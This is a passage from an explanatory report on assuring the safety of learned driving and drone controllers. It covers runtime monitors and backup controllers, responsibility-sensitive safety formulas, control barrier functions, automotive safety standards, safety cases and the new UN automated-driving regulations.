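Teoh and colleagues mention that the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. A crash like this adds one to Waymo's pedestrian crash count, which stands at 7 against a benchmark of 93. Investigators can also ask whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school, which can't be determined from the count.

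The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service is a more extreme example. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her, probably adding to her injuries. The main issue was how the Cruise car behaved after the first impact, in a situation so rare that no realistic number of test miles would have included it. A safety case can still cover that situation if an engineer thinks to ask what the car should do when a person is underneath it.

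NHTSA's investigation of Avride, a smaller robotaxi company, ended in a recall. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, NHTSA found 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin in which Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow or stationary ones, or hit objects jutting into the lane. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat every time, so it is unsafe to assume that supervisors catch nearly everything. Avride replied that its crashes per mile were falling. In August 2026 it recalled all 223 affected vehicles for a software fault in changing lanes and merging, and planned to update them by the end of the month.

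## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

Tests and road records can miss a rare fault, so engineers also use runtime monitors, which check a controller in operation and can override its commands. In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally operates the machine, and a switch selects between it and a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to 1998 and credit the engineer Lui Sha with the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". The backup can be slow or uncomfortable because it only has to keep the machine safe.

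### Switching while recovery is still possible

A machine can be impossible to save before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time. To account for such cases, *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) separates admissible states, which break no safety limit now, from recoverable states, in which the backup controller can keep the machine within its limits from then on.

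The monitor must switch to the backup controller before the vehicle leaves the states from which the backup can recover. Because the monitor checks only at intervals, it needs a margin at least as large as the change that can happen between two checks. If a car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second and the monitor checks 20 times a second, the margin must be at least one metre.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance, which leaves little work for the onboard computer but becomes intractable for complicated machines. Alternatively, the computer can simulate the backup's manoeuvre before each command and check that it ends safely. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this forecast becomes less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. With run-time checks, engineers don't have to verify the backup in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of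 Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to keep groups of F-16 aircraft apart, and proved that the aircraft would not collide even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

### One takeover on the road

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye, includes a formula for the distance at which a switch should act. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes hard, and the rear car speeds up for its whole response time before it brakes too. To avoid a collision, the rear car needs a gap of

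safe distance = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)² / (2 · b_r) − v_f² / (2 · b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b_r, while the front car brakes by at most b_f. Take two cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car:

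20 · 0.5 + ½ · 2 · 0.5² + 21² / 8 − 20² / 16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

Suppose a learned planner follows a lorry at this speed and slowly lets the gap shrink from 50 metres. At 40.4 metres the switch hands control to the backup, which begins to brake within half a second. If the lorry brakes hard, the backup keeps braking and stops just short of it.

If the lorry keeps going, the danger passes almost at once, because at 19.9 metres per second the car needs a gap of only 39.8 metres. A simple switch would then return control to the planner, the planner would close the gap again, and the car would jerk as control switched back and forth. Engineers call this chatter and can prevent it by latching the switch, which keeps the backup in control until a stricter condition holds, such as a gap of 50 metres.

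*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in the traditional Simplex design, the backup controller stayed in control permanently after a takeover. The paper's version returns control to the neural network and also retrains it. Retraining may prevent another takeover, but it also changes the network that engineers tested.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following the rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_f. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car needs a gap of 45.4 metres, and with only 40.4 it could hit the front car at about 6 metres per second. A higher b_f makes the rule safer but spreads traffic out. At the extreme, the formula treats every car ahead as already stopped, which here means a gap of 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators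 to choose the values, since these determine what one driver may assume about another. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) adds that the required responses can be quite harsh for passengers.

### One aborted landing

A landing drone's backup may be to climb away and try again. In *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck*, Shankar, Prachand and colleagues (2026) landed a 3.2-kilogram drone on a platform that followed recorded ship motion, rising and falling by up to 70 centimetres. A network trained by reinforcement learning chose the drone's velocity, and a monitor checked each descent with a control barrier function.

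A control barrier function, h, is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The monitor requires

dh/dt + γ · h ≥ 0

where γ is a positive number that engineers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it has to fall more and more slowly, so it never becomes negative. Shankar and colleagues define h as the height left over after braking:

h = clearance − (v² − v_L²) / (2 · a)

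The clearance is the height of the landing gear above the deck, and v is the closing speed between the drone and the deck. The acceptable touchdown speed v_L is set to 0.3 metres per second, the available braking a to 0.7 m/s², and γ to 3.6 per second. At a closing speed of 0.8 metres per second, the drone needs 0.39 metres to slow to v_L. If it isn't braking yet, h falls at 0.8 metres per second, and the condition fails once h drops below 0.8 / 3.6, or 0.22 metres. The monitor's condition therefore fails at a clearance of about 0.6 metres, unless the drone has begun to brake.

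The onboard computer checks the condition 20 times a second. After three failed checks in a row, it overrides the network, and the drone climbs to hovering height and waits four seconds. The computer then erases the network's memory of the failed approach and lets it try again. The drone landed in all 51 test flights. It landed on the first approach in 24 of the 31 flights where motion-capture cameras supplied its position, and in 10 of the 20 where it used its own camera.

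An error in learned dynamics reduces the margin because the drone may brake less than the formula assumes. Suppose Neural-Lander's 1.47-kilogram drone used this monitor, and its network predicted 0.5 newtons too much lift, the worst error in the stability example. The controller would command too little thrust, and the drone would lose 0.34 of its 0.7 m/s² of braking. It would then need 76 centimetres to slow down instead of 39. An abort that began at 0.6 metres, with 22 centimetres apparently to spare, would come about 15 centimetres too late. Engineers can put the weaker braking into the formula, which would cause more aborts, but they first need a bound on the learning error, as the stability proof does.

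Measuring the force in flight can reduce that error. Shankar and colleagues' monitor measures the drone's acceleration instead of predicting it. *LBA-CBF* (2026) checks 250,000 candidate forces against the drone's last few movements and uses the one that fits best. In tests, this kept a small drone clear of an obstacle while a load swung beneath it, although the model covered only horizontal motion.

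### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

Both of these monitors check the machine's physical state, while another kind checks the network's inputs for distribution shift. For Neural-Lander, this can be a range check, like the one for the helicopter weight estimator, that flags descents faster than any in the training data.

The drone's computer can also check the network directly by comparing each predicted force with the true force, which it calculates a moment later from the measured acceleration. If the two differ by more than 0.5 newtons for several steps, the computer can fade out the network's correction. The drone can still climb away using the remaining conventional controller.

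DAVE-2 has no such check, because nothing measures the correct steering command. Engineers can train a second network to compress and redraw the training images, and treat a badly redrawn image as unfamiliar. They can also train several steering networks and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *ARGUS* that detecting unfamiliar conditions and low confidence is often impractical in real time on limited hardware. They also note that driving networks can fail in scenes very similar to their training data, which a detector of unfamiliar images would not flag.

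False alarms are a serious problem because danger is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of dangerous ten-second stretches of driving and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. If one stretch in 10,000 is dangerous, the detector will raise about one correct alarm and 100 false ones in 28 hours of driving, which means a needless takeover about every 17 minutes. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but also miss more of the real dangers. Evaluating a monitor therefore requires its detection rate, its false-alarm rate, and the frequency of danger on the roads where the car will drive.

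### Argus

Argus, from November 2025, adds a monitor and a backup to an existing end-to-end planner without changing the planner. It builds a map of the surroundings from the car's cameras, predicts how the car and other road users will move over the next three seconds, and looks for three hazards: a collision, a missed red light or stop sign, and a car that has stopped for no good reason. It enlarges the predicted outlines of moving objects to allow for errors.

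A takeover for a collision or a signal requires more than one alarm. In the settings that worked best for the planner UniAD, four of the last five checks had to show the hazard, and control returned after 20 clear checks. The backup plans a path around obstacles, so it can steer past roadworks as well as brake. It sets the speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car.

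Wang and colleagues tested Argus with three planners on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. They also ran Argus with perfect information about the surroundings, taken from the simulator.

| Planner | Success rate alone | With Argus | With Argus and perfect perception | Collisions per km alone | With Argus | With Argus and perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
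| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

Argus halved the collisions of three planners without retraining them, which is a substantial result. But the paper's headline figure, a 150 percent improvement in driving score, is misleading because it averages a 54 percent gain on Bench2Drive with a 247 percent gain on 20 longer routes, where scores rose from below 1 to about 2 out of 100. No planner completed any of the longer routes without a violation, with or without Argus.

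The table also shows that perception errors cause only a small part of the remaining collisions. Even with perfect information, the cars hit something about four times per kilometre. In those collisions, the monitor must have predicted other road users wrongly or reacted too late, or the backup could not avoid the crash. The routes are designed to be dangerous, so these rates do not apply to ordinary roads.

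Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as necessary if it came in the three seconds before a violation. Argus caught 94 percent of violations, and 64 percent of its takeovers were necessary by this measure. On ordinary roads, where hazards are rarer, a much smaller share of takeovers would probably be necessary. In a test on ten routes with UniAD, acting on a single alarm caught every violation, but only 30 percent of the takeovers were necessary. Waiting for eight alarms in ten checks raised that share to 60 percent but caught only half of the violations.

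The paper also gives a formal guarantee that the car stays safe if perception and the motion model are accurate. Two practical details weaken this guarantee. The backup's speed formula uses a braking value of 20 m/s², roughly twice what a good road car can manage on dry tarmac. Each check also takes about 0.37 seconds. A simulator can pause for the calculation, but in a real car with the same computer, four checks would take about 1.5 seconds, in which the car would travel 29 metres at 20 m/s.

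### Why the network still matters

Even with a monitor, it is better in practice to require some trust in the network. Hobbs and colleagues say that a properly assured monitor guarantees safety whatever the main controller does, but they add that a monitor should increase confidence in safety and does not replace "some level of confidence" in the main controller.

In commercial aviation, "extremely improbable" means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. If a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, the monitor and backup together can fail on at most one error in a million to meet that standard. Argus's monitor missed about one violation in 17. If the network made dangerous errors a thousand times less often, the monitor and backup could fail on one error in a thousand and still meet the standard.

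The monitor also needs reliable perception. If the car in the RSS example overestimates the gap by 3 metres, it brakes 3 metres too late and could hit the front car at almost 5 metres per second. The problem is worse for DAVE-2 because its network reports neither the lane's position nor the distance to other cars, so a monitor would have to extract both from the images. Argus's hazard check takes 4 milliseconds when given perfect information, so perception accounts for nearly all of Argus's 0.37 seconds. Argus also uses a neural network for perception, which makes the monitor's simple rule dependent on a second complex network.

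If the planner and the monitor use the same cameras, both can miss the same hazard. Glare like that in NHTSA's Tesla investigation could hide a lorry from both. In one of the ship-deck landings, the camera-based velocity estimate failed and read zero throughout the descent. A drone with zero velocity needs no braking distance, so the monitor had no basis for intervening. The drone cut its motors at 0.54 metres per second, just above the limit of 0.5. A separate sensor, such as radar, would help more than a second program using the same camera.

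Unnecessary interventions can also be dangerous. Wang and colleagues cite a report of a Tesla, allegedly in self-driving mode, that braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a multi-car pile-up. For the drone, a needless abort wastes only a few seconds. In all ten aborts under camera guidance, the true margin was still positive, and in eight it would have stayed positive without the abort. The velocity estimate lagged by about half a second, so the monitor still registered a fast descent after the drone had slowed down. But ten aborts in 20 landings would drain a delivery drone's battery, and climbing is safe only if the air above is clear.

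The designers of Auto GCAS, a US Air Force system that pulls fighter jets away from the ground, took this risk seriously enough to rank preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Even with that ranking, the system saved an F-16 student in May 2016 who had passed out in a turn and was diving toward the Arizona desert.

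Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landings, when an aircraft has to approach the ground. A drone has the same difficulty in the last few centimetres of its landing. Shankar and colleagues' drone cuts its motors within 7 centimetres of the deck, because the autopilot would not recognize a landing on a moving surface. Nothing can then correct its fall for about a fifth of a second. In the camera-guided flights, its average closing speed rose from 0.27 metres per second at the cut-off to 0.63 at contact. Higher up, a drone with a nearly empty battery may have no safe way to climb, and a car on a motorway may have nowhere safe to stop.

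### What ASTM F3269 asks

The main industry standard for runtime monitors and backup controllers in drones is F3269, from the standards body ASTM. It first appeared in 2017, and the current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers run-time assurance as an alternative for software that developers cannot assure through the traditional paperwork, such as a neural network. Whether an authority accepts that alternative depends on the approval rules.

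The standard places four kinds of assured parts around the unassured function. An input manager checks sensor data for consistency before the other parts use it. A safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch selects one output, and one or more recovery functions keep the aircraft in a safe state. A safety assessment sets the assurance level that these parts must meet. In an account written before the standard's final text, Nagarajan and colleagues explain that without these parts, the network itself would have had to meet that level.

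Designers also have to set two limits. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) defines an outer bound, whose violation counts as a failure of the whole system, and a trigger threshold derived from that bound. The threshold has to leave time for sensing, deciding and recovering. For example, at a vertical speed of 0.8 metres per second, the ship-deck drone's height changes by 40 centimetres during the half-second delay in its velocity estimate alone.

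The most demanding idea in the standard is coverage, which means that every point where the network may operate must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Nagarajan and colleagues say that designers must close any gap with new monitors or recovery functions, or forbid operation there. For Neural-Lander, switching off the network's correction could cover most of the descent. The last few centimetres are harder because the drone must pass through them to land, so designers cannot forbid operation there. They would have to show that a fall from that height is harmless.

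A drone can reach a safe state without landing safely. In one of the standard's examples, a German cargo drone ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, which protects people on the ground even if it destroys the drone. In another, a human pilot is the backup for a neural flight controller. Driverless cars and unsupervised delivery drones do not have that option.

ASTM says the standard can allow developers to update the network after approval with few changes to the approval. This would be a major advantage over evidence from mileage, which an update can invalidate. This approach works only if the monitor and backup cover the new network's errors, including errors the old network never made. According to the standard, its architecture may not suit every use. It fits Neural-Lander fairly well because a few measured quantities describe most of what can go wrong. It fits DAVE-2 badly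 because the input manager would first have to turn camera images into reliable data for the monitor.

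## What approval of a learned driving system requires

In most large car markets, a company needs an authority's approval to sell a car with a learned driving system. In the United States, the company certifies the car itself, and the authority investigates if something goes wrong. Either way, someone has to decide from bounds, simulations and road miles whether the system is safe enough. Four industry standards describe how to prepare for that decision, and they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

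### Four standards

ISO 26262, the oldest of the four, deals with malfunctions in a car's electronics and software. Engineers grade each possible malfunction by how badly it could hurt someone (severity, S, from 1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it matters (exposure, E, from 1 to 4) and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (controllability, C, from 1 to 3). The standard combines the grades in a table, which amounts to adding them up:

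S + E + C = 7, 8, 9 or 10 → Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) A, B, C or D

A sudden unwanted turn at motorway speed scores 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which puts it at ASIL D, the strictest level. The usual target at that level is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. A memory error that changed one of DAVE-2's weights would be a random hardware fault, and the car's computer could catch it by checking the stored weights against a checksum.

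None of this helps when every part works as designed. In simulations by Ghalan and colleagues, two steering networks left their lane in low sun without any fault in the chip or the code. Under ISO 26262, developers are also expected to break safety requirements down into a software design and test the software against it. This is difficult for a learned network, as it is under the aviation standard DO-178C, because individual weights can't be traced to requirements.

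ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep. Triggering conditions are the circumstances that expose a weakness in the system. Developers try to make the known ones harmless and find the unknown ones.

Engineers can estimate how often future takeovers will have a cause they haven't yet seen. Suppose 200 takeovers in a road trial had 60 different causes, 30 of which appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of causes seen once by the number of takeovers, so about 30/200, or 15 percent, of future takeovers will have a cause that isn't on the list. With a learned controller, the list is the weak point of this method. Someone has to decide whether "low sun" and "low sun on wet concrete with worn paint" are one cause or two, and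 the network provides no basis for deciding. Retraining can also remove one weakness and introduce another, which makes the old list unreliable.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to components that contain AI. Developers derive safety requirements for the component from those for the whole car, set requirements for the training data, test the component, and monitor it after release. This works well for a pedestrian detector, which might have to find 9,999 of every 10,000 pedestrians within 50 metres, but less well when one component does all the driving, because its requirements are then almost the same as the car's. "Keep the car in its lane" is a reasonable requirement for DAVE-2, but engineers can't easily work out from it which images to collect or how large an error on one image they can tolerate.

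UL 4600, first issued in 2020, is a standard for the safety case of a vehicle that drives without human supervision. Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised Tesla's crash figures, led the writing. Most of the standard is a long list of topics the case has to address, and an assessor independent of the developers checks that it does. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test. That makes it easy to apply to a network, since little in it depends on hand-written rules. However, a company could address every topic with a weak argument, and the assessor would have to notice the weakness.

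### How a safety case handles doubt

A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. The mixed-trained highway network from the work by Ghalan and colleagues can serve as an example. A case for driving it in fog might look like this:

- Claim: at 20 miles per hour on this highway, fog will not push the car out of its lane.
- Support 1: fog of any strength in the tested range shifts the average steering by less than the tolerance. The evidence is the computed bound.
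- Support 2: a car whose steering stays within that tolerance stays in its lane. The evidence is the calculation from the lane width, plus the simulated laps.
- Support 3: the network reacts to real fog as it does to the simulated kind. There is no evidence yet.

Writing the case this way makes the gap in the third line hard to overlook and gives reviewers specific points to challenge. Safety engineers call a concrete reason for doubt a defeater. Some defeaters contradict a claim, such as a lap on which the car left its lane in fog. Others give a reason to doubt that accurate evidence supports the claim. Averaging the steering error over a whole lap is a defeater of this kind for the second support, because the average can hide a short, large error.

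The engineers could answer that defeater with a moving average over a few seconds. If they can't answer a defeater, they can either narrow the claim or record the doubt as a remaining risk and have a named person accept it. A claim narrowed to simulated fog, for example, is not much use to an authority. A case that lists no defeaters is suspicious because it usually means nobody looked for them.

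Doubts also add up. If a claim needs four supports and the engineers are 95 percent sure of each, their confidence in all four together may be as low as

1 − 4 · 0.05 = 0.80

or 80 percent. A long argument therefore needs very strong evidence at each step, or separate lines of evidence for the same step.

Manalu and colleagues found a mismatch between the written reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model, and the paths it plans. This mismatch would be a defeater if a developer's safety case used the model's sentences as evidence that the car moves left around stopped lorries for the right reason. The developer would have to narrow the claim to what the model has detected.

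The developers who write the safety case usually want the car to go on sale, so they have a reason to stop looking for defeaters too early. How far an outsider may check their work depends on the law.

### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two sets of requirements for automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain (ODD). The two sets have nearly the same technical content but different legal force.

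UN Regulation No. 185 is for places that approve vehicles before sale, including the EU, Japan and South Korea. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that such regulations bind a country once it applies them, and that participating countries recognise each other's approvals. No authority can approve a car under No. 185 yet, because it is not in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the participating countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

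Its companion, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, needed no waiting period. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU and Britain, established it by consensus on the day of the vote, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. But it doesn't bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) states that a country that votes for it is expected to start incorporating some or all of the text, and to explain in writing if it finds it can't.

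No. 185 covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It starts at Level 3 automation, where the person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over when the system prompts them to. It excludes driver assistance, which a human must supervise at all times.

The general standard is that the system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The US carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), objected to this wording in the January draft because it has no agreed measure. Consumer Reports (2026), which otherwise wants stricter rules than the carmakers, also asked how anyone would measure it. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the negotiators respond by treating the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, and the negotiators do not presume that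 any approach is better than another.

Crash statistics generally compare a driving system with the average driver, not a careful one. Suppose careful drivers crash half as often as average ones. A system that crashes 82 percent less than average would then crash 64 percent less than careful drivers. A system that crashes 40 percent less than average would crash 20 percent more than careful drivers, although its manufacturer could still advertise the 40 percent reduction.

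### The evidence a manufacturer has to bring

The rules rely mainly on the manufacturer's processes, safety case and reports from the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) records that Japan's representative contrasted this approach with strict test methods and pass/fail criteria when introducing the drafts in March 2026.

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures it uses to find and control risks. UN News (2026) reports that this must cover the driving system's whole life and pass an audit. The draft also extended the safety management system to suppliers. For a learned controller, that ought to include the contractors who label the training data, since marking old lane lines as current can do as much damage as a faulty steering part.

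The carmakers' association complained that much of this repeats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and suggested that compliance with those standards should count where they cover the same subject. That seems sensible for brakes and wiring, but it would work poorly for a steering network because neither standard focuses on training data.

Next, the safety case must describe the system, its ODD and its safety concept, and argue from evidence that the system is safe within that domain. The January draft also required an independent review, but did not specify whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer. The carmakers wanted to allow this if the reviewer belonged to a separate part of the organisation. An internal reviewer knows the system better and can see confidential data, but an external one is less likely to feel pressure to meet a launch date.

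Manufacturers are expected to combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and to show that each test environment is credible. For simulation, the draft even covered the qualifications of the individual people who work on the tools. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wanted authorities to look at the simulator's results instead. It is probably right, since comparing DAVE-2's simulator with real drives would have shown more about the simulator than its engineers' qualifications would.

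Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists four ways to judge whether tests cover enough scenarios: by operating environment, by the car's required skills, by type of scenario and by the rules of the road. It says that no single one can document coverage alone. Even a small ODD produces too many combinations to test. Ten conditions, such as light, rain and road surface, with four possible values each, give 4^10, or about a million, combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. They would find a network that fails in low sun on wet roads, but could miss one that fails only when the road markings are also worn.

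The authority may also run its own confirmatory tests on a track, on the road or in simulation, and it can choose situations at the edge of the ODD or outside it. These tests can expose flaws in the safety case, but they can't replace it. If a car passes 50 of them, its failure rate in similar situations could still be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer has to monitor it. Consumer Reports describes three kinds of reporting in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on serious events, and periodic reports on trends. It wanted the reports to include miles driven. The carmakers worried about trivial reports. By their reading, they would have to report an injury if someone bought a bandage for it at a pharmacy, or a car that needed towing because of a broken sensor.

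Near misses could give an earlier warning than crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of such warning measures on recordings of human drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure, the distance to the vehicle ahead, ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3 percent of the time. This is useful for human driving, but a network may crash in other ways, for instance by following a tar seam out of its lane on an empty road, where there is no vehicle ahead.

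### End-to-end systems under the UN rules

The rules are meant to be technology-neutral. No. 185 has no separate requirements for end-to-end driving, so a network has to satisfy the same text as a program made of hand-written rules. However, a draft of the companion regulation contained a statement on the use of artificial intelligence. Two industry associations submitted a clarification of that statement in December 2025, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025).

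The clearest disagreement is over collisions. The January draft stated that the car's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". The carmakers called this unachievable, because sensors get blocked and other people behave unpredictably. The engineering society SAE has proposed a more practical reading for the approval stage. If the car is in a collision during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the driving system contributed, show how the final version deals with it.

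The idea of a "root cause" is hard to apply to an end-to-end network. Look traced some of UniAD's simulated crashes to its planner by swapping in another one, but DAVE-2 has no separate planner to swap. Its engineers could add scenes similar to those it failed in to the training data and check that the new network passes them, but a pass would show only that the symptom had gone.

An October 2026 paper from Japan, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy. It also says that their decisions are hard to understand, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find. Japan wants the negotiators to identify the issues, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then draft amendments.

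Reproducing the behaviour should be the easiest of these problems when a network's weights are fixed. DAVE-2's network takes images of 66 by 200 pixels with three values per pixel, so at 30 images a second, the last 30 seconds before a crash would fit into about 36 megabytes. With those images and the exact version of the network, an investigator could replay every command. No. 185 requires cars to store data on automated driving, but a replay would need a record of everything the network received. Newer planners with several cameras and a memory of earlier moments would need much more storage. A replay shows only what the network did, so to learn why, the investigator would have to change parts of the images and see whether the steering changes.

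Special rules for end-to-end AI are unlikely soon. The topic is one of many listed for the second phase of the negotiations. The group responsible first meets on 7 December 2026 in The Hague and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. Its terms of reference require technology-neutral rules, which may make it hard to agree on requirements for one kind of software.

The Netherlands has proposed another approach, an AI management system alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Auditors would check how a company handles its data, develops and tests its models, and controls changes to them. The proposal is meant to avoid both product-specific AI tests and a new approval for each updated model. Avoiding product-specific tests is understandable, since developers would soon train their models to pass a fixed test. Avoiding new approvals is risky unless the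 company has to test each new version as a whole, because a well-run process can still produce a bad network. Sixteen of the networks that Ghalan and colleagues trained with the same procedure failed the stricter of their pass marks.

British officials have looked at whether a supplier could get approval for the driving system alone and sell it to several carmakers. That would avoid repeating the same audit for each car, but they see problems in dividing the requirements and the legal responsibility between the supplier and the carmaker. Camera position would add another problem, because a network trained on images from a camera 1.4 metres above the road would receive a different view in a van. This would affect DAVE-2 too, even though its steering output does not depend on the car's geometry.

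### The same question in four legal systems

| Place | Who decides before sale | Main rule for automated driving | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | an approval authority | EU Regulation 2022/1426, with UN No. 185 to follow | EU rule in force; No. 185 due around 30 January 2027 |
| China | an approval authority | GB 44721:2026 | published; new types from 1 July 2027, all types from 1 July 2028 |
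| United States | the manufacturer | no federal safety standard for automated driving | comments on voluntary guidance open until 31 July 2027 |
| Britain | the government | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | passed; full operation planned for the second half of 2027 |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set rules for approving fully automated vehicles before the UN did. An amendment in 2026 widened its scope and brought it closer to the UN text. The EU's AI Act applies to cars only indirectly, through vehicle rules like this one.

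China's standard is mandatory and covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and lorries. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if the person in a Level 3 car doesn't take over when asked, the car must bring itself to a safer state and be able to change lanes to do so. Stopping in a live motorway lane would be simpler but more dangerous. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that China's representative told the UN negotiators in January that the national rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. More detail gives developers a clearer target, but it can also become outdated quickly and may tempt a company to train for the listed situations.

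In the United States, a federal standard has to be objective enough for a manufacturer to test its own car against it, and "drive like a careful human" is not. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the staff to approve safety cases before sale, and that no country yet has the technical capacity to review them in the depth that the UN draft expects. The Alliance would accept a documentation rule with audits instead. Consumer Reports fears that safety cases would then become "unreviewed self-attestations", and wants an independent assessment by NHTSA or outside experts.

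A safety case that nobody outside the company reads is a weak safeguard. But a reviewer who can't judge a simulator or a training set causes delay without adding much safety, and the carmakers' doubts about regulators' capacity apply to European authorities too. For now, NHTSA is asking for comments on voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, roadworks and driverless deployment.

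Consumer Reports also asked US adults about a "vision test" to check that a self-driving car can detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human can. In its December 2024 survey, 59 percent strongly supported the test and another 20 percent somewhat supported it. A car that reports the objects it detects could take this test directly. With a network like DAVE-2, testers could only put an object in the road and watch whether the steering changes. If it didn't change, they couldn't tell whether the network had missed the object or had detected it without changing course.

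Britain's Act sets nearly the same standard as the UN rules, that of careful and competent human drivers, and makes a named company responsible for how the car drives. This is useful when a learned system fails, because no programmer wrote the rule that failed and the driver may not have been watching the road. The lawyer Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help prepare for the introduction of automated vehicles in Britain too.

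### Tesla's route into Europe

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) reached European roads in 2026 without meeting any of these requirements for automated driving. They did not apply because it is legally classed as driver assistance. The person behind the wheel is still the driver, so the authority has to judge the human and the machine together.

The normal rule for such systems, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), took effect in September 2024 but did not allow everything that FSD does. Tesla therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, an exemption for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the conflict and present test results showing that the car is at least as safe as the rules are meant to make it. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country unless other countries choose to accept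 it. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, granted Tesla one in April 2026.

Approval for the whole EU requires authorisation from the European Commission. Representatives of the member states vote on the authorisation, which needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries that together have at least 65 percent of the EU's population. That vote is still pending. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

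Tesla's main public evidence compares FSD with manual driving on each class of road. These figures are much more relevant to driver assistance than to a driverless car, since they measure the human and machine together, which is what the authority is approving. But they are biased because drivers choose when to use FSD, and they describe roads outside the EU because the data come from 2025, before the European launch. The clearest early European figures are for highways, so they are weak evidence about a narrow Amsterdam street full of cyclists.

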